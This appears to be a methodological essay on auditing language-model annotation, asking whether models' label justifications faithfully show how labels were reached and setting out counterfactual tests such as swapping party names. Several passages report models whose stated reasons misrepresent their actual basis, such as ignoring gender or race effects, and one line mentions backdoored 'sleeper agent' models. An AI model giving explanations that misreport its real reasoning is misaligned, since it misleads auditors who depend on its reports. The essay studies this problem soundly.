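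Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models had an advantage even though they don't produce reasoning before they answer, as did GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, so the advantage doesn't come only from models rereading their own reasoning.

In the same table, explanations from other models delivered 88% to 95% of the gain, so the advantage of a model's own explanations is small. Claude's explanation can't be a record of how GPT-5.2 reached its label, so most of the gain must come from something the models share, such as similar ideas about why employees leave. The few points of difference between the columns are therefore much better evidence about whether justifications show how labels were reached than the gain of about a third.

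Some of the gain may also come from correcting the readers' tendency to expect a label change too often. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the label stayed the same, depending on the reader. With explanations, the range fell to 12% to 20%. An explanation could produce some of this drop just by making the original label look secure.

Stronger readers gained less. The two best, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about 5 points, roughly a quarter of the possible improvement, while the other three improved by 11 to 12 points, about a third. Another useful baseline would be to always predict that the label stays the same.

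### People and other kinds of question

Auditors are usually people, and the best evidence about human readers is less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions with and without its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

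The participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the new question, but helped less when the question changed a condition they didn't cover. Sometimes a convincing detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as "persuasive but not diagnostic".

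A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini had to predict how each model would answer another question about the same passage. The table compares the gains in the three studies.

| Task | Reader | Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
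| Two labels for short texts | Five language models | Before or after the label | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| StrategyQA | Weaker language model | Before the answer | 30.2 |
| StrategyQA | Weaker language model | After the answer | 31.5 |
| StrategyQA | Stronger language model | Before the answer | 14.9 |
| StrategyQA | Stronger language model | After the answer | 15.6 |
| StrategyQA | 28 people | Both kinds | 2.0 |
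| Questions about a passage | GPT-5 mini | Before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-5 mini | After the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |

The language models' large gains on StrategyQA don't necessarily mean that they understood the explanations better than people did. The models could decline to predict when they judged the information insufficient, while the human participants always had to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between yes and no, probably because it often declined to predict. An explanation that only got the model to guess would therefore raise its score. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a human auditor.

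The passage study is the only one in which explanations written before the answer did much better, probably partly because its second question often concerned the same facts as the first. Step-by-step reasoning about the passage could therefore come close to answering the second question. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage covers an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

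Hong and Roth tested how much of this help was specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. GPT-5 mini gained 24.0 points when it used Llama 3's reasoning to predict Llama 3's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it used the same reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, most of the benefit carried over to predicting models that hadn't written the reasoning.

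Mayne and colleagues found that format had the opposite effect in the Qwen models. The short explanations in the visible answer led to better predictions than the full reasoning, which was more than five times as long on average. A team therefore can't assume that a reader will learn more about the model's labels from longer reasoning.

### Highlighted words and changed concepts

Some codebooks include an instruction to quote or highlight the words behind a label. An attribution method can select such words without asking the model, by measuring how strongly each word affects the label's score. A common version, Input×Gradient, calculates how much a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word would change the score, then multiplies that by the numbers. A large result suggests the word mattered.

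Fayyaz and colleagues compared the two approaches with the masking test, hiding the chosen words and checking whether the prediction changed. The words the models named were less faithful than those the attribution methods selected. The test somewhat favors the attribution methods, because masking a word and calculating its gradient both measure how sensitive the output is to that word. But a model that could report the basis of its label should also name words whose removal affects the prediction.

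The test can also fail when a model gives nearly every text the same label, because masking words then rarely changes the label and any list of words looks unfaithful. Before further training, some of the models did this, and some did little better than chance. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the open models on the tasks and tested them again. Their results may explain why earlier studies of highlighted words reached different conclusions.

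Fine-tuning also widened the gap between the two kinds of highlighting. On pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy considerably. The overlap between the attribution method's words and the words people had marked rose from 44.6 to 49.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the overlap for the words the model named fell from 43.1 to 30.0. So training a model to label more accurately may not improve the words it names.

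A model's list can leave out words that people would choose. On claims checked against evidence, words picked at random had an overlap of 33.9 with people's choices. Before fine-tuning, the words named by the three open models scored 20.9 to 28.8, while GPT-4 Turbo's scored 43.2. Poor overlap doesn't prove that the named words were unfaithful, since the models may have relied on different words from the ones people chose.

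Single words are also a poor unit for sarcasm. Removing "Great" from the senator post leaves "Just what we needed", which may still read as sarcastic. In the passage study, when Hong and Roth told GPT-5 mini which words an attribution method had ranked most important, its accuracy changed by between −1.1 and 0.6 points. Naming the most important sentence instead raised accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

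Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) work with concepts instead of words in *Walk the Talk?*. As Mayne and colleagues describe it, a language model lists the concepts in a question and the values each could take, then changes one concept at a time. If a change alters the answer, that concept influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the explanation mentions that concept. For the senator post, the concepts might include the author's tone, the senator's party and the occasion of the speech.

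Mayne and colleagues report that Matton and colleagues found explanations to be less faithful on ethical questions. They criticize the Matton method for changing only one concept at a time, which misses combinations and can create impossible cases. When they applied it to their own data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Still, changing one concept at a time shows more clearly which one was responsible, because when two change together, it's unclear whether one or both changed the label.

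### Tests with a known rule

Researchers rarely know the true basis of a label, so they have to infer it from changes in the output. They can avoid this by training a model on a rule they chose. Reassigning definitions only gives the model a new rule to read, which it may ignore.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained five models to imitate simple classifiers. In one experiment, each input was a list of eight numbers *x*₁ to *x*₈, and the researchers fixed eight weights *w*₁ to *w*₈. The correct label was 1 if

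*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ > 0

and 0 otherwise. The models learned to give the label in response to one command and an explanation in response to another. Each explanation worked through the sum and ended with a label. The models produced the answer and the explanation separately, so neither could influence the other.

After training on both tasks, Mistral 7B's explanations described the right rule and applied it to reach the correct label in every test case. Its direct answers were correct, and therefore matched the explanations, only 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The direct answers evidently came from some other process, so checking an explanation against the rule would reveal no errors but do little to predict the model's label.

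The researchers then had the models write a short sequence of intermediate results first, and use it to produce both the answer and the explanation. Mistral 7B got every answer right, and every answer agreed with its explanation. The models often copied the intermediate results into both. This fits the evidence that written steps matter most when a model can't do the task without them.

The experiment is an extreme case, because adding up eight products in one step is much harder than recognizing an insult, and the researchers had taught the models what an explanation should look like. In ordinary annotation, a model that justifies its label after giving it can see the label and will usually argue for it, so the justification is less likely to contradict the label openly. But the model can still recite a codebook rule correctly, and even apply it correctly in the justification, without having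 used it to choose the label.

Work on reported decision weights gives more reason for optimism. If researchers train a model to count an insult twice as heavily as sarcasm, they can ask it how much each counts and compare its answer with that ratio. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) study such reports in *Self-Interpretability*, and argue that models can describe the internal processes behind their decisions and that training improves the descriptions. Mayne and colleagues cite this paper among several studies in which fine-tuning made models report internal information more accurately, and suggest that such training might also make explanations more faithful. A team couldn't assume that improvement in the model it uses for annotation unless the model had been trained this way.

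### Whether an auditor needs more than prediction

Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure only the consistency of outputs, and their objection applies to simulation tests too. They give "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions, as an example of how consistent outputs can hide what happens inside a model. Conversely, a model might use the same internal components for its labels and its justifications and still contradict itself.

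They propose a more detailed measure of how the model uses its input, based on Shapley values, which divide a change in the output among the parts of the input. To calculate them, researchers hide different combinations of parts and average how much each part adds. Suppose the probability of "hostile" for the senator post is as follows.

| Visible to the model | Probability of "hostile" |
|---|---|
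| Neither the sarcasm nor the name | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm only | 0.90 |
| Name only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The sarcasm adds 0.60 to the probability when it comes first and 0.25 when the name is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. The name adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.05 when the sarcasm is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.225. The two values add up to the full increase of 0.65. The name's Shapley value shows that it can contribute, even though it could look irrelevant when both are present, because removing it then lowers the probability by only 0.05.

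Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, applies the same calculation to the words of the justification and compares the results with those for the label. If the name contributes a third of the increase for the label but almost nothing to the justification, the two don't match. Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and found that different tests gave different results for the same models and data. They don't claim that CC-SHAP establishes faithfulness, since the input could contribute similarly to the label and the justification through different internal processes.

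For many audits, it is enough that a justification predicts the model's labels on other texts. To find out what its "hostile" category contains, a team needs to know which posts the model will put there. An explanation written by another model would also work if it predicted those labels.

But the objection matters when the team uses a justification as a record of how the model reached a particular label. Accurate prediction can't show that the justification is such a record, because explanations from other models predict nearly as well. The objection also matters when the texts change, because labels and justifications that come from separate processes may agree on the kinds of posts the team tested but diverge on a new topic or in another language. The agreement also weakens as the cases become less alike. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell as they allowed the second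 profile to differ from the first in more features.

A faithful justification can also have no predictive value. In one self-driving car dilemma, where five people would die either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked a case arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help a reader predict the next choice. Being honest about this kind of uncertainty doesn't raise a model's score under the NSG formula.

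### How average gains can hide a bias

In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, explaining that its principle is to take no active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same two versions. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the results, but a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

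Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models they list, and in less than 9% for the commercial ones. These figures have no baseline, so they include cases the readers would have got wrong even without the explanation.

NSG also varied widely across datasets. It was 42.8% on the diabetes profiles but 6.0% on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's NSG averaged 33.7% over all seven datasets but was −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning its explanations there made predictions worse.

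Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations were especially misleading about sensitive features by calculating a relative risk, the rate of highly misleading explanations when a feature changed divided by the rate when it didn't. In the income data, it was clearly above 1 for education and occupation, and about 1 for race, sex and age. The researchers take this as a sign that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant features, and are not hiding social biases.

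That is reassuring about large, systematic effects, but a relative risk of 1 doesn't show that the explanations mention race whenever it affects the label. The calculation includes all pairs in which race changed, and race may have made no difference to the label in most of them. An explanation that never mentions race will predict those labels correctly. In one of the errors they describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its income prediction when race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

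A high average gain can go together with a bias that no justification mentions. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of posts. In 950 pairs, the wording changes. In the other 50, only the senator's name changes, and this alters the label in 20 of them. The justifications always cite the wording, so a reader expects the label to stay the same when only the name changes, as they would have without the justifications.

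| Pairs | Correct without justifications | Correct with justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes (950) | 665 | 760 |
| Only the name changes (50) | 30 | 30 |
| All (1,000) | 695 | 790 |

Accuracy rises from 69.5% to 79.0%, an NSG of about 31%, which would be typical of the stronger models that Mayne and colleagues tested. But the label changes in 40% of the 50 pairs that differ only in the name, and the justifications don't help the reader predict which ones. The gain for these pairs is therefore zero, but the team would see this only if it reported them separately.

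## What an auditor can learn from justifications, and the tests that must accompany them

If a team has a language model label 10,000 posts about politicians and keeps its justifications, an auditor can find some errors by comparing each justification with the post and the codebook. This comparison usually won't reveal whether a party name affected the labels. To find that out, the team has to change the name and run the model again.

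### Errors that reading can find

| Question | How to check | Does the check require a faithful justification? |
|---|---|---|
| Is a quotation genuine? | Search the post for the quoted words | No |
| Did the model misstate a rule? | Compare the justification with the codebook | No |
| Does the justification contradict the label? | Read them together | No |
| Is a codebook entry unclear? | Look for the same misreading on many posts | No |
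| Did the party name affect the label? | Look for the party in the justification | Yes |

If the model quotes "a disgrace" from a post that doesn't contain those words, the justification is wrong, however the model reached the label. If the model labels a post hostile and explains that its author admires the senator, someone should recheck the post.

A justification that misstates a rule is harder to interpret. Suppose several justifications treat any criticism of a policy as ridicule. The codebook may have misled the model, or the model may have chosen "hostile" for another reason and then cited the rule that best fit. Without finding out which, the team can rewrite the rule and check whether the labels improve on posts it hasn't used before.

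Tai and Li organize their codebook audit this way, starting with errors in the labels. They compare the model's labels with human ones to find the weakest categories, and then the pairs of categories that the model confuses. When Llama-3.3-70B coded reports of political violence in Pakistan, its precision for government attacks on civilians was 0.85, meaning that human coders gave the same label to 85% of the reports it put in that category. Its recall was only 0.46, so it missed more than half of the reports that human coders put there.

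For each major pattern of error, a reviewer reads five affected documents, or up to ten if the cause is still unclear, and assigns each case to one of four sources:

- **Model error:** the written rule clearly supports the human label.
- **Problem with the human label:** the rule clearly supports the model's label, or the human coders labeled similar documents inconsistently.
- **Codebook defect:** the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, and clearer wording would fix it.
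- **Substantive question:** no wording will settle the case until the researchers decide what they want to measure.

Tai and Li treat the model's justifications "only as supplementary information" in this review. They revise the codebook only when the same explicit problem recurs in most of the documents under review, and they test the revision on separate documents. In both of their applications, the revisions reduced the errors they had diagnosed. Testing on separate documents limits the harm a misleading justification can do, because any bad revision it suggests must still succeed on them.

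Tidy documentation can make it look easier than it is to certify that no improper factor affected the labels. In *Auditing genAI reasoning in qualitative analysis*, Baidwan (2026) followed Google's NotebookLM through 12 prompts as it coded eight interview transcripts. The tool retrieved supporting evidence after it had made its coding decisions, and it resolved ambiguous passages without showing the alternatives. Its output looked like a rigorous audit report, but Baidwan couldn't independently verify it. This is a small case study of one tool, but any prompt that asks for a label, a rule and a quotation can produce output that looks similarly rigorous.

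### Can readers tell sound reasoning from unsound?

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's reasoning at least looks different when the model is wrong, as reviewers may hope. Ten open-weight reasoning models read Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents and predicted their answers to questionnaires on topics such as social support and sleep. The researchers then analyzed 204 chains of thought sentence by sentence, half from predictions with lower error and half from those with higher error.

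The models often found relevant messages in both the more accurate and the less accurate examples. In the more accurate ones, they tracked whom a remark concerned and whether it matched the question. In the less accurate ones, they often treated a visible event as proof of a feeling. One model identified friends' offers of help to a participant and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the participant had reported 0. Another discounted many supportive exchanges and predicted 0 for a participant who had reported 3.2.

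Ding and colleagues found that models could express doubt or go back over an earlier step and still assign a score that the messages didn't support, so these signs of caution were a poor guide to whether a score was justified. One model noted that nothing in the messages tied a participant's tiredness to social media. It then treated the missing evidence as a score of 0, but the participant had reported 3.33.

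For coding, this suggests that a reviewer should check whether the cited evidence is enough for the label and should give little credit for hedging. Sarcasm in the senator post directly supports the label "ridicules a politician", but it would be weaker evidence if the codebook asked whether the author felt angry. However, Ding and colleagues compared examples whose errors they already knew and didn't test whether a reader could sort the chains of thought without knowing the errors. Their task is also harder than most coding, because the correct answers came from the participants rather than the messages.

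*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one can detect unfaithful reasoning case by case. Two experts read over 1,000 chains of thought that four models had written for questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and labeled each one faithful or unfaithful. They discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97.

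That agreement shows that the experts applied similar criteria, but not that they were right, because they had only the question, the reasoning and the answer. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and arguments that favored the chosen option. In one case, a model traced the word "coma" to Greek and correctly answered that it had never been an abbreviation. The experts called the reasoning unfaithful because it seemed to overturn an earlier step without explanation. Even if it did, that flaw in the argument wouldn't show how the model reached the answer.

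The experts also judged the reasoning unfaithful in 52% of cases with a wrong answer and 23% of cases with a right one. They had been told that reasoning with mistakes can be faithful, so they may have been reacting to real differences in faithfulness. They may also have found it easier to suspect reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Shen and colleagues then tested how well automatic methods reproduced the experts' labels. The table gives the range of F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, over the four sets of questions.

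| Method | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole chain of thought | 65–79 | 42–71 |
| Cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes | 29–53 | 11–63 |
| Random guessing | 35–47 | 10–38 |

The researchers conclude that language models are the best detectors. Another explanation is that the language model and the experts were doing the same thing, since both read the text using similar definitions. Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the answer depended on it, which a reader can't tell from the text. Low agreement between this test and the experts may be due to flaws in the experts' labels as much as in the test. Shen and colleagues describe the signs in the text as practical substitutes for the hidden process, and leave checking whether the two match to future work.

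A better test of readers would use labels whose basis someone has already investigated. The team could mix posts where swapping the party name changed the label with posts where it didn't, then ask people to sort them using only the justifications. If the model wrote "the author uses sarcasm to mock the senator" for posts in both groups, readers couldn't use that justification to tell which group a post belonged to.

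### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Reading a model's output can also make a reviewer less independent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster. The annotators adopted many of the suggestions, so their labels as a whole moved towards the model's.

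This matters most when a team uses the same labels to evaluate the model. Suppose a person working alone would disagree with the model on 30 posts out of 100, but accepts its label on 20 of these after seeing it. Measured agreement rises from 70% to 90%, although the model hasn't changed. In the experiment, scoring the model against labels made with its help raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

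The experiment tested suggested labels but not what justifications add, a question that *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) addresses more closely. People who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and therefore with each other, than people who saw no explanations. The study links this to overreliance. It argues that explanations help people reject bad advice only when the explanations are easy to check, and that checking an explanation of a text label means rereading the text closely. It recommends procedures that make people think before they accept an answer.

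Explanations can raise agreement by persuading reviewers to accept wrong labels or by helping them see that a label is right. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to give reviewers right and wrong labels, with and without justifications, and compare how often they accept each kind. Until a team has such evidence for its own reviewers, it is safer for them to code each post before they see the model's label or justification. They can read the justification afterwards, and the team should keep both their first label and any revision.

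### Human coders misreport their reasons too

A defender of automated coding could object that people don't meet this standard either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to what influenced their judgments and give reasons that merely seem plausible. A human coder might mark the senator post as hostile because of the senator's party, but sincerely cite the sarcasm as the reason.

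The objection is fair, but researchers don't usually base their trust in human coding on the coders' stated reasons. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, start from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's view that content analysis aims at "replicable and valid inferences from texts". Coders provide evidence of replicability when they work independently from the same codebook and reach the same labels. Krippendorff's alpha measures this as

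α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

The calculation doesn't use any coder's explanation. If human coders' reasons are also unreliable, that is an argument against relying on anyone's reasons, and it doesn't make a model's justifications better evidence.

Researchers can hold models to the same standard of agreement, and recent models do fairly well. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, coded them independently, and had 13 models apply the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the human alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The human coders had no training in the codebooks and never discussed difficult cases, so a trained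 team would probably set a higher standard.

Agreement between coders, whether people or models, doesn't rule out a bias they all share, such as the same reaction to a party name. The danger seems greater when one model labels everything, because two runs of the same model are hardly independent. Even different models may have learned similar associations from similar training texts. A team of human coders can at least include people with different politics.

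But models are much easier to test for such a bias. As long as each request starts without the earlier ones, a model can code the senator post again under another party name as if for the first time, which a person who has just coded it can't do.

### A worked audit

To compare what an auditor would find by reading the justifications and by swapping party names, suppose the prompt states each politician's party. Suppose also that swapping the party name would change 800 of the 10,000 labels (8%), and that 8 of the justifications for those 800 labels (1%) mention the party. Assume for now that no other justification mentions the party and that the model always gives the same label to the same prompt.

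An auditor who reads 200 randomly chosen justifications should expect 200 × 8/10,000 = 0.16 mentions of the party. The chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15.

About 85% of such audits would find nothing. The auditor would have to read about 3,100 justifications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, and that mention wouldn't show how many labels the party had changed.

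Now suppose the team swaps the party name in 400 randomly chosen posts and runs the model again. It should expect about 32 changed labels. If it finds exactly 32, the 95% confidence interval for the share of labels affected is roughly 5% to 11%. The test takes 400 extra requests, and a program can count the changes.

The result for reading depends heavily on how often the justifications acknowledge the party.

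| Affected justifications that mention the party | Expected mentions among 200 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 96% |

With an acknowledgement rate of 20%, the auditor would almost certainly find a mention. But three mentions in 200 justifications could easily be mistaken for a minor problem, even though the party had changed 8% of the labels. Swapping the name gives the same estimate in all three cases.

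Swapping the party name can't prove that the name never affects a label. If none of the 400 labels changed, the true share of labels that would change could still be as high as about 0.75% (the one-sided 95% limit), or 75 posts in 10,000. The result also applies only to the names the team tried and the place where it changed them. If a post itself contains the party's name, changing only the context line creates a contradiction, and that contradiction, rather than the new name, might change the label.

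### Separating the party's effect from random variation

Models often give different labels to the same prompt. Suppose the team sends the original prompt twice for each of the 400 posts, and 12 labels differ. Then some of the 32 labels that changed after the swap would probably have changed without it. Subtracting 12 from 32 leaves 20, or 5% of the posts.

For a codebook with two labels, it's possible to work out what this subtraction measures. Let *p* be the probability that the model labels a particular post hostile with the original party name, and *q* the probability with the other name. Two answers to the original prompt differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two answers to the swapped prompt differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One answer to each prompt differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average variation within the two prompts from the variation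 between them gives

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)².

If the party decides the label completely, *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, or the reverse, and the result is 1. If the party has no effect, the result is 0, even if the model's labels vary a lot between runs. The team needs to repeat the swapped prompt as well as the original, because the labels can vary more under one than the other.

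The formula can make many moderate shifts look like almost nothing. If the party name raises the probability of "hostile" from 0.5 to 0.7, the result is only 0.04. The team should also report the difference in the share of hostile labels between the two names, which would be 20 percentage points here. Random changes tend to cancel out in that difference, but real effects in opposite directions can too, so the team needs both numbers.

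Repetition makes the estimate less biased but also less certain. If the counts of 32 and 12 are treated as independent, the interval around the remaining 5% runs from about 2% to 8%. Using 1,600 posts instead of 400 would halve the interval's width.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter the labels even at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes random variation. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts that were meant to be equivalent and had two models sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. At temperature 0, accuracy ranged across the prompts from 55% to 81% for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B.

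GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer. It did worst when asked what kind of answer someone would expect "if someone asks the following question". The models tested are small and old, and the two prompts arguably aren't quite equivalent. The wording mattered less when the models judged whether political claims were true.

In the party test, then, any change to the context line may change some labels. The team can check this by editing the line without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "Party:" with "Political party:". If that edit changes as many labels as swapping the parties does, the swap is poor evidence of political bias, and the model is too sensitive to wording, which is a separate problem.

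### An audit procedure

For the 10,000 posts, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a simple random sample and have at least two people code it independently, without seeing the model's labels or justifications.
2. Review the disagreements, revise unclear codebook entries and test the revisions on other posts.
3. Run several models and several wordings of the prompt, and have people review posts on which the models disagree.
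4. Swap party names and other details that shouldn't matter, and repeat the original and changed prompts.
5. Label the whole collection, then have people code a fresh random sample and use it to correct the estimates.

The initial sample has to be random because reviewing only suspicious posts would miss those to which all the models give the same wrong label. The sample also shows how well people can apply the codebook. If they often disagree with each other, a model's failure to match one of them is weak evidence against the model. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the codebook for one of their 14 studies, agreement among the human coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models agreed more with the human coders too. The coders had coded the same texts before, so familiarity may account for some of their improvement. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions,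 which is a reason to test a revised codebook on the model that will use it.

Posts that divide several models are a good place for people to look for unclear rules. For a codebook with two labels, Nakamura and colleagues measure disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of models that choose one of the labels. The value is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three human coders agreed and 0.250 where they didn't. Disagreement among crowd workers, on the same measure, was 0.14 higher on the ten texts per study where the models agreed least than on the ten where they agreed most.

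Reviewing only the posts on which the models disagree is a poor way to find a bias that all the models share. If every model reacts to a party name in the same way, they will agree on the affected posts, and nobody will review those posts. The team therefore still needs to run the swaps in step 4, using the model and prompt that will produce the final labels.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to vary the prompt and the model and to repeat each combination. In its demonstrations, choices such as the prompt's wording or the model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. One remedy is to label each item with several prompts and take the most common label. Using ten prompts instead of one, Liu reduced the variation in agreement between prompts by about 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%, at ten times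 the cost. Voting reduces the influence of any single prompt but would preserve a party effect that appears with all of them.

### Correcting the estimates

Camuffo and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy can bias a later analysis when its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 posts are about one party and 5,000 are about another, and the model mislabels 500 posts. If all 500 are non-hostile posts about one party that the model labels hostile, the measured share of hostile posts about that party rises by 10 percentage points.

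The usual remedy is to estimate the errors from posts that people have coded and subtract them. Let Ŷᵢ be 1 if the model labels post *i* hostile and 0 otherwise, and let *Yᵢ* be the human label, coded the same way. *Sᵢ* is 1 if post *i* is in the human-coded random sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of being in that sample. The corrected value is

Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (*Sᵢ* / π)(*Yᵢ* − Ŷᵢ).

The average of this over all the posts is approximately the share of posts the model labels hostile, minus the model's average overcount in the human-coded sample. In one example, people have coded 200 posts about each party.

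| | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile according to the model | 34% | 26% | 8 points |
| Model's overcount in the human-coded sample | 6 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Corrected share | 28% | 25% | 3 points |

Most of the apparent gap came from the model's errors. But if the model and the human coders disagree on 12% of the posts about each party, the corrected gap is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the team can no longer claim that posts about party A are more hostile, even if the true gap is 3 points. To reduce the uncertainty to 2 points, the team would need about 2,300 human-coded posts for each party.

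Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, found the same trade-off on a large scale. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models, tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels, and compared each conclusion with the one that followed from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

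Correction methods reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were combined without correction. A small human-labeled sample can therefore be more useful than a huge model-labeled one when a false discovery would do serious harm.

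The 31% rate assumes the human labels are correct, an assumption Nakamura and colleagues reject for ambiguous texts. It also comes from models that are no longer the strongest, so the rate may well be lower now. Errors were most common among results near the threshold of statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%. An 8-point gap that barely reaches significance therefore deserves more suspicion than one that reaches it easily.

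Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt design choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This can be consistent with Liu's results, because a change in wording can reverse a particular result even if no style of prompt is safer on average. A dishonest researcher who chose among the study's models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

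Some posts have no single correct label for a correction to recover, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the share of hostile posts as a range. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts are ambiguous and 2,700 of the other 9,000 are hostile, the share is between 27% (if none of the ambiguous posts count as hostile) and 37% (if they all do). When many posts are ambiguous, the range is uninformative, but a single percentage would be misleading.

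### What to archive and report

Justifications belong in the archive, because someone may later want to check their quotations or study how they change when a name does. They are of little use without the prompts and settings that produced them. The team should keep:

- the exact model version, the date of each run and all settings, including whether reasoning was on
- every version of the codebook, with the reason for each revision
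- the full prompts and the order of the output fields
- the raw outputs, including repeated runs and invalid answers, with any reasoning text marked as raw or as a provider's summary
- the human labels, how the team drew the sample, and what the coders had seen when they assigned each label
- the results for every model and prompt the team tried, including those it rejected.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tested. Otherwise a reader can't tell a sensible choice from a search for the desired result. Nakamura and colleagues advise reporting agreement among people, among models, or between the two, calculated on the random part of the sample. Including the posts selected because models disagreed would make agreement look lower than it is in the collection.

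The published article should say what the team used the justifications for. If the team used them to find unclear codebook entries, readers can check that claim against the log of revisions. Justifications cannot show that party did not influence the labels, so the team can instead report how many labels changed when it swapped the party names, how many changed when it repeated the same prompt, and how many posts it tested.
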